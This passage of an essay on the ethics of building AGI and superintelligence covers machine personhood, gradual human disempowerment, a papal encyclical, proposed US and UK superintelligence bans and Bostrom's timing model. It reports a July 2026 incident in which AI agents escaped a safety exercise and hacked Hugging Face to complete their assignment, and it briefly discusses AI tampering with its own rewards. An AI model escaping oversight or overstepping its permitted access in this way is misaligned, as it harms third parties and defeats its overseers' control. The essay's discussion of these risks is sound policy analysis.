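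Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, recounts the philosopher Steve Petersen's attempt to avoid this conclusion by arguing that people could design machines that love to serve and would be happier the more orders they followed. Mark Walker had already objected, in 2006, that designers who build in a desire to serve deny the machine the chance to choose its own life. Balistreri agrees with Walker, and thinks the objection holds even if the machine is happy. A pill that made human slaves enjoy their work wouldn't justify slavery, though Petersen could answer that the pill changes someone who already had other wishes, whereas the machine never had other wishes.

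If Walker is right, making an AGI safe raises a moral problem of its own. Balistreri thinks it is wrong to program a person's goals but acceptable to shape them through education, because a pupil can later reject what the teacher taught. Yet many plans for safe AI involve fixing the system's goals, monitoring what it does and keeping the power to switch it off. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) raises a related worry about systems that might be in constant mental suffering while their makers prevent them from altering their own rewards. To the makers, this is a sensible precaution against a machine that cheats, but if the machine is a person, it looks more like preventing someone in pain from relieving it. So nobody can assume that an AGI could be both safe for people and free. Balistreri concludes that if people can't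 shape such machines' values through education, they may have to prevent machines from becoming persons.

The harder cases are those in which nobody knows whether the machine is a person, and Schwitzgebel describes the dilemma they pose. If people give such machines full rights, they may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests. A fire crew might save two machines and leave a man to die, even though the machines had never felt or wanted anything. If people refuse them full rights, they may be enslaving and killing persons, possibly by the million. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against creating systems whose moral status is unclear. Developers could still build machines that clearly lack moral status, and machines that clearly have it, provided they treat those machines accordingly.

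Joanna Bryson would allow only machines that people owe nothing. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that because people are going to own robots and use them as tools, they should build only robots that it is not wrong to own. Despite the essay's title, she is not defending the ownership of persons. On her view, companies can avoid the ethical problem by choosing what kind of robots to design.

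Bryson's advice would answer most of the objections about the machine if developers knew how to follow it. An engineer can easily leave out a robot's sad face, but would need to know what produces consciousness to leave that out too. A developer who is unsure can still decline to build, and in that case Bryson's advice and Schwitzgebel and Garza's lead to much the same decision.

Another reply is that lives worth living are good, so creating happy machines might be a reason in favor of AGI. Balistreri discusses Julian Savulescu's principle that people who want a child should have the one they expect to have the best life. Nothing in the principle limits it to human children, so a machine with a longer and happier life might be the better choice. Balistreri doesn't welcome this, since it could lead people to stop having human children. On a person-affecting view, however, a happy machine that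 is never built misses out on nothing, so its possible happiness is no reason to build it.

The reply works better against Beckers than against the objection to ownership. Every child will suffer at some point, and hardly anyone thinks that makes it wrong to have children. Beckers agrees, because most human lives contain an acceptable amount of suffering and no child could suffer on the scale he fears for AI. So if developers had good evidence that a machine's life would go well, their position would be something like that of ordinary parents. But parents don't own their children. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child might have a life worth living and would never have existed without the sale, yet the couple have clearly done something wrong.

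### What researchers and the public think

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about these questions in May 2024. It defined a system with subjective experience as one that perceives things from its own point of view and can have feelings such as pleasure or pain. Each respondent saw a random half of the policy statements, so only part of the sample answered each one.

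| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 17% agree, 59% disagree (n = 262) | 41% agree, 31% disagree (n = 385) |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 41% agree, 33% disagree (n = 265) | 27% agree, 46% disagree (n = 384) |
| Governments should ban it | 15% agree, 66% disagree (n = 264) | 31% agree, 41% disagree (n = 383) |

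The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know. More of the public agreed than disagreed that developers should never build such a system, but more opposed a government ban than supported one. Some people apparently think that building it would be wrong but that the state shouldn't forbid it.

The 41% can't be read simply as concern for machines, because it may also reflect fear for human safety. In the same survey, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and an objection based on that danger would no longer apply if the system were safe. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't separate the two motives. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, and they may not be typical.

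The median respondent in each group thought there was a 60% chance that people could recognize a conscious machine, which is a weak basis for Bryson's policy or for Schwitzgebel and Garza's.

The survey also bears on whether AGI would have to be conscious. In it, 70% of researchers (n = 283) and 63% of the public (n = 417) thought an AI could develop a scientific theory as well as a skilled human without any subjective experience. For therapists, though, 43% of researchers and 68% of the public thought subjective experience was necessary. These are opinions, not evidence about how minds work, but Metzinger also sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness. The objections about suffering would not apply to an AGI that felt nothing, and the objections about ownership would apply only if something other than feeling can make a machine a person.

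### People whom nobody needs

An unconscious AGI could still weaken people's control over their societies. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this control without any AI rebelling. Governments and economies serve human needs partly because they need people to run them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them content, and employers need workers, who can quit or strike. If AI can do all of these jobs more cheaply, people lose that leverage even if elections continue.

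No one has to intend this. A company that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Each replacement can look sensible on its own. The changes can also reinforce each other, as when companies that no longer need workers spend their profits lobbying a government that no longer depends on taxing wages.

Kulveit and his co-authors think this could end with humanity permanently losing its influence, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody died. An AGI project with no risk of permanent disempowerment would by definition avoid that outcome, but people could still lose a great deal of power that they might, with luck and effort, win back. Regular payments from AI profits wouldn't prevent that loss. Someone who lives on payments that other people can cancel is better off than someone with nothing, but has less bargaining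 power than a worker whose employer can't manage without her.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he objects to building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, because he thinks they would replace people. He favors powerful AI tools that help people while leaving them in charge. By this standard, a program that designs proteins for a team of biologists would be acceptable, but a system that could run the whole laboratory, and every other laboratory, would not.

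An obedient AGI could also weaken self-government. A minister's AI advisers might produce a year's worth of policy work overnight. Every morning she could approve it or send it back, but she couldn't follow most of the reasoning, and ministers who insisted on following it would get much less done. She would still have the legal authority to decide, but after a few years it would be hard to say what she contributed, and even harder for voters to hold her responsible for the policies.

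The loss of purpose is more personal. Optimists often point out that people still enjoy chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. This is good evidence that people can care about doing something a machine does better, but nobody ever depended on chess players the way patients depend on a doctor. A doctor who learns that her patients would do better without her loses something that a hobby doesn't replace. Roles such as friend and parent are safer, because part of what people want from a friend or parent is that particular person.

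### The Catholic Church on AI

The Catholic Church has developed the best-known recent objection based on human dignity. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, presents humanity with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city in which God and people live together. The encyclical builds on *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. According to the priest Antonio Spadaro, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Magnifica Humanitas*, that note held that intelligence in the fullest sense involves conscience, responsibility and openness to truth. If machines can't have these, even a very capable AGI lacks intelligence in this sense, and the Church, whose concern is with what happens to people, has little reason to worry about enslaving it.

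*Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence* (Cakirtekin, 2026) quotes the encyclical as saying that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Taken literally, that would seem to rule out superintelligence, whoever built it. But the encyclical also teaches that human dignity is a gift from God and doesn't depend on what a person can do, according to Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical*. On that account, a machine could outperform people at everything without surpassing them in worth, just as a gifted child isn't worth more than a disabled one.

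The encyclical gives no final verdict for or against AI, as Where Peter Is also notes, and the Pope presented it alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. He would probably not have done that if he thought developing advanced AI was simply wrong. The letter does reject transhumanism, which treats human limits as defects for technology to remove. CommBox's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* quotes it as saying that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". Decker hopes that AGI will bring immortality, and on this view he is wrong about what is good for people, even if the technology works. Someone dying at thirty might reasonably ask which limits the Pope means, and the letter does accept that technology can heal.

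Much of the rest is about power. According to OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'*, the Pope says a "more moral AI" isn't enough if only a few people decide what is moral, and he wants political action that can slow things down so that communities can still take part and ask questions. This objection is about process, since it would apply even if the few chose well. He also calls for independent audits and ways for people to appeal, which governments could provide.

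### Whether better institutions would be enough

Defenders of AGI can reply that most of these losses are the fault of institutions. If people become poor or powerless, the cause is the law that allowed it, and a country could change that law. It could guarantee everyone an income and a vote, reserve certain offices for humans, and require that a person be able to explain every major decision. Retired people are an encouraging example. Most employers no longer need them, but they vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to cut their pensions.

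However, retired people live in societies that still run on human labor, and many of their children work. Nobody has seen a democracy in which no one's work was needed. Countries that live on oil are a rough comparison, and some political scientists think their governments answer less to citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. Norway has both oil wealth and democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work. The reply is therefore plausible but untested. Guarantees might hold, but the people relying on them would have lost one of their main ways of enforcing them.

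The competition that Kulveit and his co-authors describe makes this harder, because a country that reserves jobs for humans may fall behind one that doesn't. That is still a problem about rules and how widely they apply. The objection from bargaining power would be much weaker if every country kept to the same guarantees, so it is conditional, even if the condition is very hard to meet.

No law can restore the purpose people get from being needed. A government could forbid AGI from practicing medicine, and a doctor would keep her job, but she would know her patients came only because the law kept them from something better. For some jobs that wouldn't matter much. A defendant may want a human jury even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, because he wants his fellow citizens to judge him. But in much intellectual work, such as auditing accounts or designing bridges, people mainly care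 about the result.

### Which objections are categorical

A categorical objection to AGI has to concern something that every AGI would have. Suffering doesn't qualify, because an AGI might feel nothing. Ownership doesn't qualify either, because the categorical ban on owning persons doesn't forbid creating them and doesn't apply to a machine that isn't a person. In practice, the ban could still stop most development, since few investors would pay billions for a machine that was free to leave.

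Every AGI would be able to do people's intellectual work, so the objection that it would make that work unnecessary comes closest of these to being categorical. But it applies more to using AGI widely than to building it, since a single system that worked only on rare diseases would leave most people's work as necessary as before. Anyone who also objects to that system must think that its mere existence makes what people do less valuable.

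This objection can also be outweighed. A doctor might grieve for her profession and still want the machine to treat her own child, and it would be hard to justify to other parents denying their sick children the same treatment so that doctors can feel needed. The objection is a real reason against building AGI, but it doesn't seem strong enough to make doing so impermissible if the benefits are large and shared.

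The possibility that AGI would suffer is a stronger reason not to build it. If there were a serious chance that millions of copies would suffer terribly, it would be hard to justify building them for the sake of cheaper goods or even for better medicine. Nobody can yet say how serious that chance is, because it depends on unanswered questions about consciousness.

### The four cases

Someone whose only objection is the machine's suffering will treat the four test cases alike, because the one-in-a-million and one-in-ten figures describe only the danger to humanity. A vote doesn't help much, because the voters aren't the ones who would suffer. Metzinger observes that no political process represents the conscious machines of the future. Unborn children aren't represented either, but parents can usually expect their child to have a decent life, and developers have no comparable grounds for confidence.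 Beckers would reject all four projects if they aimed at a conscious AI, but his argument would give no reason to reject any of them if the system clearly had no inner life.

The objection to owning persons also leads to the same conclusion in all four cases. If the machine is a person, owning it is slavery, and a majority has no right to approve slavery, even by a lawful vote.

Authorisation matters to people worried about self-government, but a single vote isn't enough. Citizens who approve a low-risk project might find ten years later that they can no longer reverse their decision. They would have a better reason to accept the project if they kept a practical way to stop or reverse it, even if doing so was expensive. An unauthorised project with the same risk would deny them the decision from the start. If the risk of extinction were one in ten, it would matter far more than any of these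 concerns, whether or not citizens had voted for the project.

Someone who cares most about being needed has the same objection to the authorised, low-risk project as to the other three. Even if a vote showed that most people would accept the loss in return for the benefits, the doctor would still have lost her patients.

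## The case for a ban that can be lifted

A person can think it is wrong to build superintelligence now and still hope that somebody builds it one day. This objection is conditional, and most of the argument is about what the conditions should be and who decides when developers have met them.

The best-known call for a ban that can be lifted is the Statement on Superintelligence, which Aguirre's Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories want developing superintelligence to be prohibited until most scientists agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first to sign, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's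 national security adviser.

The signatories don't all expect the ban to end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it as a demand for "adequate safety measures" and not a ban "in the usual sense". The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be something people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists could never truthfully call it controllable, and the ban would last forever. Both men could sign because the wording only forbids lifting the ban too early and doesn't oblige any government to lift it later.

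### Scientific consensus

The condition about scientists is an outcome condition, because their agreement matters as evidence of what will happen, much as a surveyor's report matters to someone buying a house. If people had a better way of knowing that a superintelligence would be safe, they wouldn't need to ask whether scientists agreed.

The signatories don't say how safe a system would have to be. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them, but a kitchen knife would fail that test. A more realistic standard would be a very low risk, such as the one in a million in the test cases. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure with decades of flying and tests of each part, but they have no such record for AGI because it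 doesn't exist yet.

The consensus must also be that superintelligence *will be* built safely, so a safe method isn't enough if developers are likely to skip it to save time. Scientists would therefore have to agree on how companies will behave, which they can't determine through computer science.

It is also unclear who should judge. Many of the people who know these systems best work for, and own shares in, the companies that build them. Their involvement would let the companies help judge themselves, but excluding them would waste a lot of knowledge. A consensus can also be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave.

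### Public support

Public buy-in is a condition on how the decision is made. Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say", and Aguirre complains that AI developers have never asked humanity whether what they are doing is OK. Aguirre's complaint would stand even if the developers were right about safety.

"Strong public buy-in" could mean a favorable poll, a referendum or an act of parliament, and the public could be one country's or the whole world's. A signatory argues in *the perpetual technological cage* for global agreement, because without it everyone would share the risks but not the gains. By that standard, American support alone wouldn't be enough, even if every company involved were American. The Future of Life Institute's own American poll doesn't settle the matter either, since the 64% it reports wanted to wait for scientists to agree, which is the other condition for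 lifting the ban.

Either condition can be met without the other. Most scientists have long regarded the genetically modified foods on the market as safe to eat, but many Europeans still don't want them. Someone who cares only about outcomes will think those Europeans are making a mistake, while someone who thinks people are owed a say will think they are entitled to refuse the foods even if they are mistaken. The opposite could happen with AI. After a few medical breakthroughs, voters might be eager for superintelligence while most scientists still thought it could kill everyone. The scientific condition would then protect the eager voters as well as the people they had outvoted. Anyone who cares about both safety and having a say therefore has a reason to keep both conditions.

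### Bans without an end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide ban with no end date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. Developers train an AI system instead of designing it part by part, so they can't choose the goals it ends up with. If they got those goals wrong in a machine far more capable than they are, they wouldn't get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest requiring international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, because nobody knows how little computing power would be dangerous.

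Their objection is conditional, because it applies to present methods and understanding. They leave open that people might build superintelligence much later, perhaps after biotechnology has produced cleverer researchers. A ban with a fixed end date would make no sense to them, since time alone doesn't help anyone understand the machine. They wouldn't accept a vote as grounds for lifting the ban either, because if their prediction is right, superintelligence would kill everyone even if a majority had approved it.

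Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that superintelligence threatens national security. In June 2026 he wrote in the online magazine Persuasion that people control even the most dangerous weapons, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any country's armed forces. He concluded that no government would gain by building one. He thinks research on controlling AI is far behind research on making it more capable, and cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models.

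Miotti adds that even if one scientist solved the problem, another company or country could go ahead without using the solution. So for him, a safe design wouldn't be enough to end the ban unless something also stopped everyone else from building unsafe ones. He gives no conditions for lifting it. He thinks governments must act soon, while building advanced AI still takes huge data centers that they can find.

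The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing" AI development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti replies that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. This is too strong, because a few extra years might give researchers the time they need to learn how to control such a machine. But he is right that if the research fails, slowing down would only delay an uncontrollable machine.

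There is a precedent for setting a limit before the technology arrives. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a peer recalled the British committee under Mary Warnock that proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research. The committee reported in 1984, when scientists couldn't keep embryos alive for anywhere near that long. They came close in 2016, and many asked for a longer limit. But Warnock's rule was easy to accept because it didn't stop anyone's work at the time, whereas AI companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

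### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September and Casar introduced the House bill on 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk reported the 3 September announcement as the bill's introduction, but the press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation".

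In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first definition includes AGI, since it covers systems that only match people. Someone who fears only superintelligence has no reason to ban those systems. The Standard describes the House bill more narrowly, as covering AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

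The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A temporary pause would cover other advanced AI, which the House bill defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023. During the pause, developers couldn't train or modify these systems or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

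Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit assets connected to the violation.

Sanders had quoted the Statement's two conditions in a March 2026 draft bill to stop the construction of AI data centers, but he and Casar left them out of the September summary. The pause would end when a government department was ready, even if scientists still disagreed about safety. The ban has no condition for ending. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to undo it. The "permanent" ban is therefore weaker than the Statement in one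 respect, because a future majority could lift it without any scientific consensus.

Sanders also objects to the owners, whom he calls "Big Tech oligarchs". But his ban applies to any person or entity, so a charity that wanted to give superintelligence away would break the law too.

Both bills were still in committee in November, when the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Casar now favors a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

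### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it. ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human-level performance. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes nearly the same definition from the bill as Sobel introduced it.

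Under the draft, anyone who developed superintelligence, on purpose or recklessly, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order its models destroyed. Good intentions would be no defense. The ban would also bind the Crown, so handing the project to a public laboratory wouldn't make it legal. This makes the ban an objection to building superintelligence rather than to private ownership.

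The draft has no clause for lifting the ban. Its definition might allow an exception, because a system that demonstrably couldn't threaten the country's security wouldn't count as a superintelligence, however capable it was. But building such a system and proving it safe would be legally risky, because the draft makes it a crime to automate AI research, and a court would give no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence instead of preventing one. Developers would probably have to persuade Parliament to change the law first.

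The bill is unlikely to pass. On the day it was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Commons scheduled the second reading, normally a bill's first full debate, for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to go little further without the government's support.

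### What exactly to ban

A ban on only finished superintelligence may come too late, because by the time anyone can confirm that a system is superintelligent, nobody may be able to stop it. Both bills therefore also restrict warning signs, or "precursors", though some of these already exist.

The American bill would ban any system with at least one of six listed precursor traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Sanders and Casar said in September that existing models can automate such research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw products that companies already use. Another is the capacity to deceive humans, which, read literally, could cover a program that bluffs at poker.

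The British draft is more carefully worded on automated research. Its rule applies when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. This would let scientists keep using AI as an assistant, but a company might comply by having an employee approve every stage without properly reviewing it.

The British definition of superintelligence has a different problem, because it might include a program that could only break into computers but exclude a brilliant mathematical system with no way of threatening the state. The program might qualify because it could disable the police, even if it were no good at biology or law.

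These are good reasons to rewrite the bills, particularly when people could go to prison for recklessly breaking them, but weaker reasons to think that superintelligence is fine to build. Nobody can say exactly how many drinks make a driver dangerous, but driving drunk is still wrong, and lawmakers deal with the vagueness by setting a limit that drivers can check. The AI bills need a similar limit. A limit on computing power is easy to check, but computing power is a poor measure of what a system can do.

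### The reply to Miotti

In a reply to Miotti, also published in Persuasion, a critic argues that the danger is closer to science fiction. The critic says that intelligence isn't one measurable thing, so it makes little sense to say that machines are about to exceed ours. The critic adds that programs have helped to write other programs since the early days of computing, and that improvement in the real world eventually levels off. The critic also finds it preposterous that machines would form their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

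The first objection doesn't help much, because Miotti's argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. A system that was better than people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design would be dangerous even if nobody could give it an overall score. Improvement may well level off, but it could level off far above the human level. Compilers also write programs, but they only translate what a programmer has written, whereas AI now helps with AI research. Reason reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but not of a runaway one.

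The point about goals is stronger, since nobody has shown that a machine would decide to kill everyone. But a machine can do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to complete their assignment.

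The critic also complains that a ban could deprive people of protection. An AI that can design a deadly virus could also help to design a vaccine against it, and advanced AI might help with asteroids, climate change or failing food supplies. Miotti and the Future of Life Institute reply that they want to ban only superintelligence and keep AI tools for medicine and science. If those tools are good enough to make the vaccine, the Statement would deprive people of little protection of this kind.

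The complaint is more damaging to the American bill. One of the bill's precursor traits is the ability to help design biological weapons, and a system that understood viruses well enough to make vaccines quickly might have that ability too. Banning such a system could leave people with less protection against natural viruses and those made without AI. The critic still thinks independent experts should test and approve the more powerful systems.

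### Conditions that nobody can meet

An opponent could also object that the Statement amounts to a permanent ban. Scientists need good evidence to agree that superintelligence is safe, and the best evidence would come from building it, which the ban forbids. If developers also need the support of nearly everyone on Earth, they may never get it.

The complaint is fair if "safely" means that no harm is possible or "strong public buy-in" means that hardly anyone objects. It is less convincing if scientists could learn enough from theory and from experiments on weaker systems, as engineers do when they test a model bridge before building the real one. No one knows whether that would work for superintelligence, because a much more capable system might behave in ways that weaker ones never did.

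If nobody ever finds a way to show that superintelligence is safe, Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody should ever build it, and it is hard to see why the lack of evidence should count in the developers' favor. The ban is harder to defend if superintelligence has become safe and the ban stays only because no one has the job of checking. Supporters could address this by naming a body to review the evidence every few years and saying in advance what evidence would satisfy it.

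### The four cases

The Statement would keep the ban in place for both projects with a one-in-ten risk, because no scientist could call that risk safe. The vote in favor of one of them would not change this, since public support can't replace scientific agreement.

A project meets the scientific condition if scientists broadly agree that its risk is one in a million and that this is safe. The ban still stays in place without a vote or some other sign of strong public support. A lawful collective decision may provide that support, though a narrow majority in one country probably isn't "strong" support for something that affects everyone.

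Yudkowsky and Soares would reject both one-in-ten projects. Their argument gives little reason to reject either one-in-a-million project, with or without a vote, but they would ask where the figure came from. Miotti would also ask what was stopping other developers from building a more dangerous machine.

The American bill would forbid all four projects if they were building superintelligence, unless the lawful decision was an act of Congress that changed the law. The British bill would forbid them if the machine could seriously damage the country's security, and would leave any exception to Parliament.

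The level of risk is also given in the test cases. In reality, a project could have a one-in-a-million risk without anyone being able to show that the risk was that low, and the Statement would keep that project banned even if the whole world had voted for it.

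## The case that the benefits justify the risk

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. If superintelligence could save them, a ban that delayed it by a year would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. Decker made a similar argument in his blog post. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies this argument and finds that even a high risk of extinction is often worth accepting. This surprised many readers because his earlier work had done much to raise concern about extinction.

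Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. Surgery could kill him on the table or give him many healthy years. Whether he should have it, and when, depends on the odds, on how much longer he would live, and on whether a better surgeon might become available if he waited. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse superintelligence still die of other causes, while someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

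Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout, so he counts only people who are already alive.

### When launching lengthens the average life

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At a constant death rate of about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

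Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then gives the average person 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x*, and no years otherwise. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so launching is better if the risk is below about 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general formula, which allows for life getting better as well as longer:

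*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *q*₀ are the yearly death rate and the quality of a year of life without superintelligence, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ are the same quantities after a successful launch. Someone with a constant death rate *m* lives another 1/*m* years on average, so 40 years corresponds to *m*₀ = 1/40 and 1,400 years to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Never launching is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Setting these values equal and solving for *x* gives the formula. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

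Superintelligence might do much less for medicine than this. If it raised the average person's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, which is still higher than most estimates of the danger. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the median expert forecast of human extinction is often around 5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Amodei's of 10% to 25%, though Amodei's estimate covers civilization-scale disasters as well as extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk close to certainty, so they can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still oppose launching.

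The limits are much lower for people who care less about years that are further away. Adding Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year to both death rates in the formula cuts the limit for 1,400 years from 97% to about 44%. It cuts the limit for 60 years from 33% to about 15%, which is lower than Bengio's estimate. Many philosophers think there is no good reason to discount a year of life just because it comes later, but the 97% limit depends on giving full weight to centuries of life that nobody has ever lived through.

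### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. A patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it, at the risk of dying first, and in the same way people could wait for safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year. If *r* is the continuous rate of that fall (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). A person's expected remaining life is then

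*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and the years that success would bring. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

and should launch immediately if it is already lower.

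With progress of 10% a year, that level is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 9.4 years to fall that far. Waiting raises the average remaining life from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch. The best waits for other cases are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
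| **0.1%** | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| **10%** | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| **50%** | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| **90%** | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, but the paper's own formula gives 31.4.)

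The longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. If it goes very fast, the danger shrinks within a year or two and there is no need to wait longer. At a moderate rate, each year of delay improves safety enough to be worthwhile, but many such years are needed.

Some of these answers are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching now is best in the basic model. With a 3% discount rate, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again, but adding some aversion to gambling with lives makes the best wait 4.4 years. Anyone who wants a date from the model has to settle several disputed questions about value first.

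Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A death rate of one in 40 a year would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 62 million. Deaths are concentrated in old age, and most people alive today aren't old. With the real death rate in the same formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait until it reaches about 6% before launching, rather than 19%. That threshold would rise somewhat as today's population aged, but starting from a 50% risk, the wait would still be well over a decade, longer than he reports.

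### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

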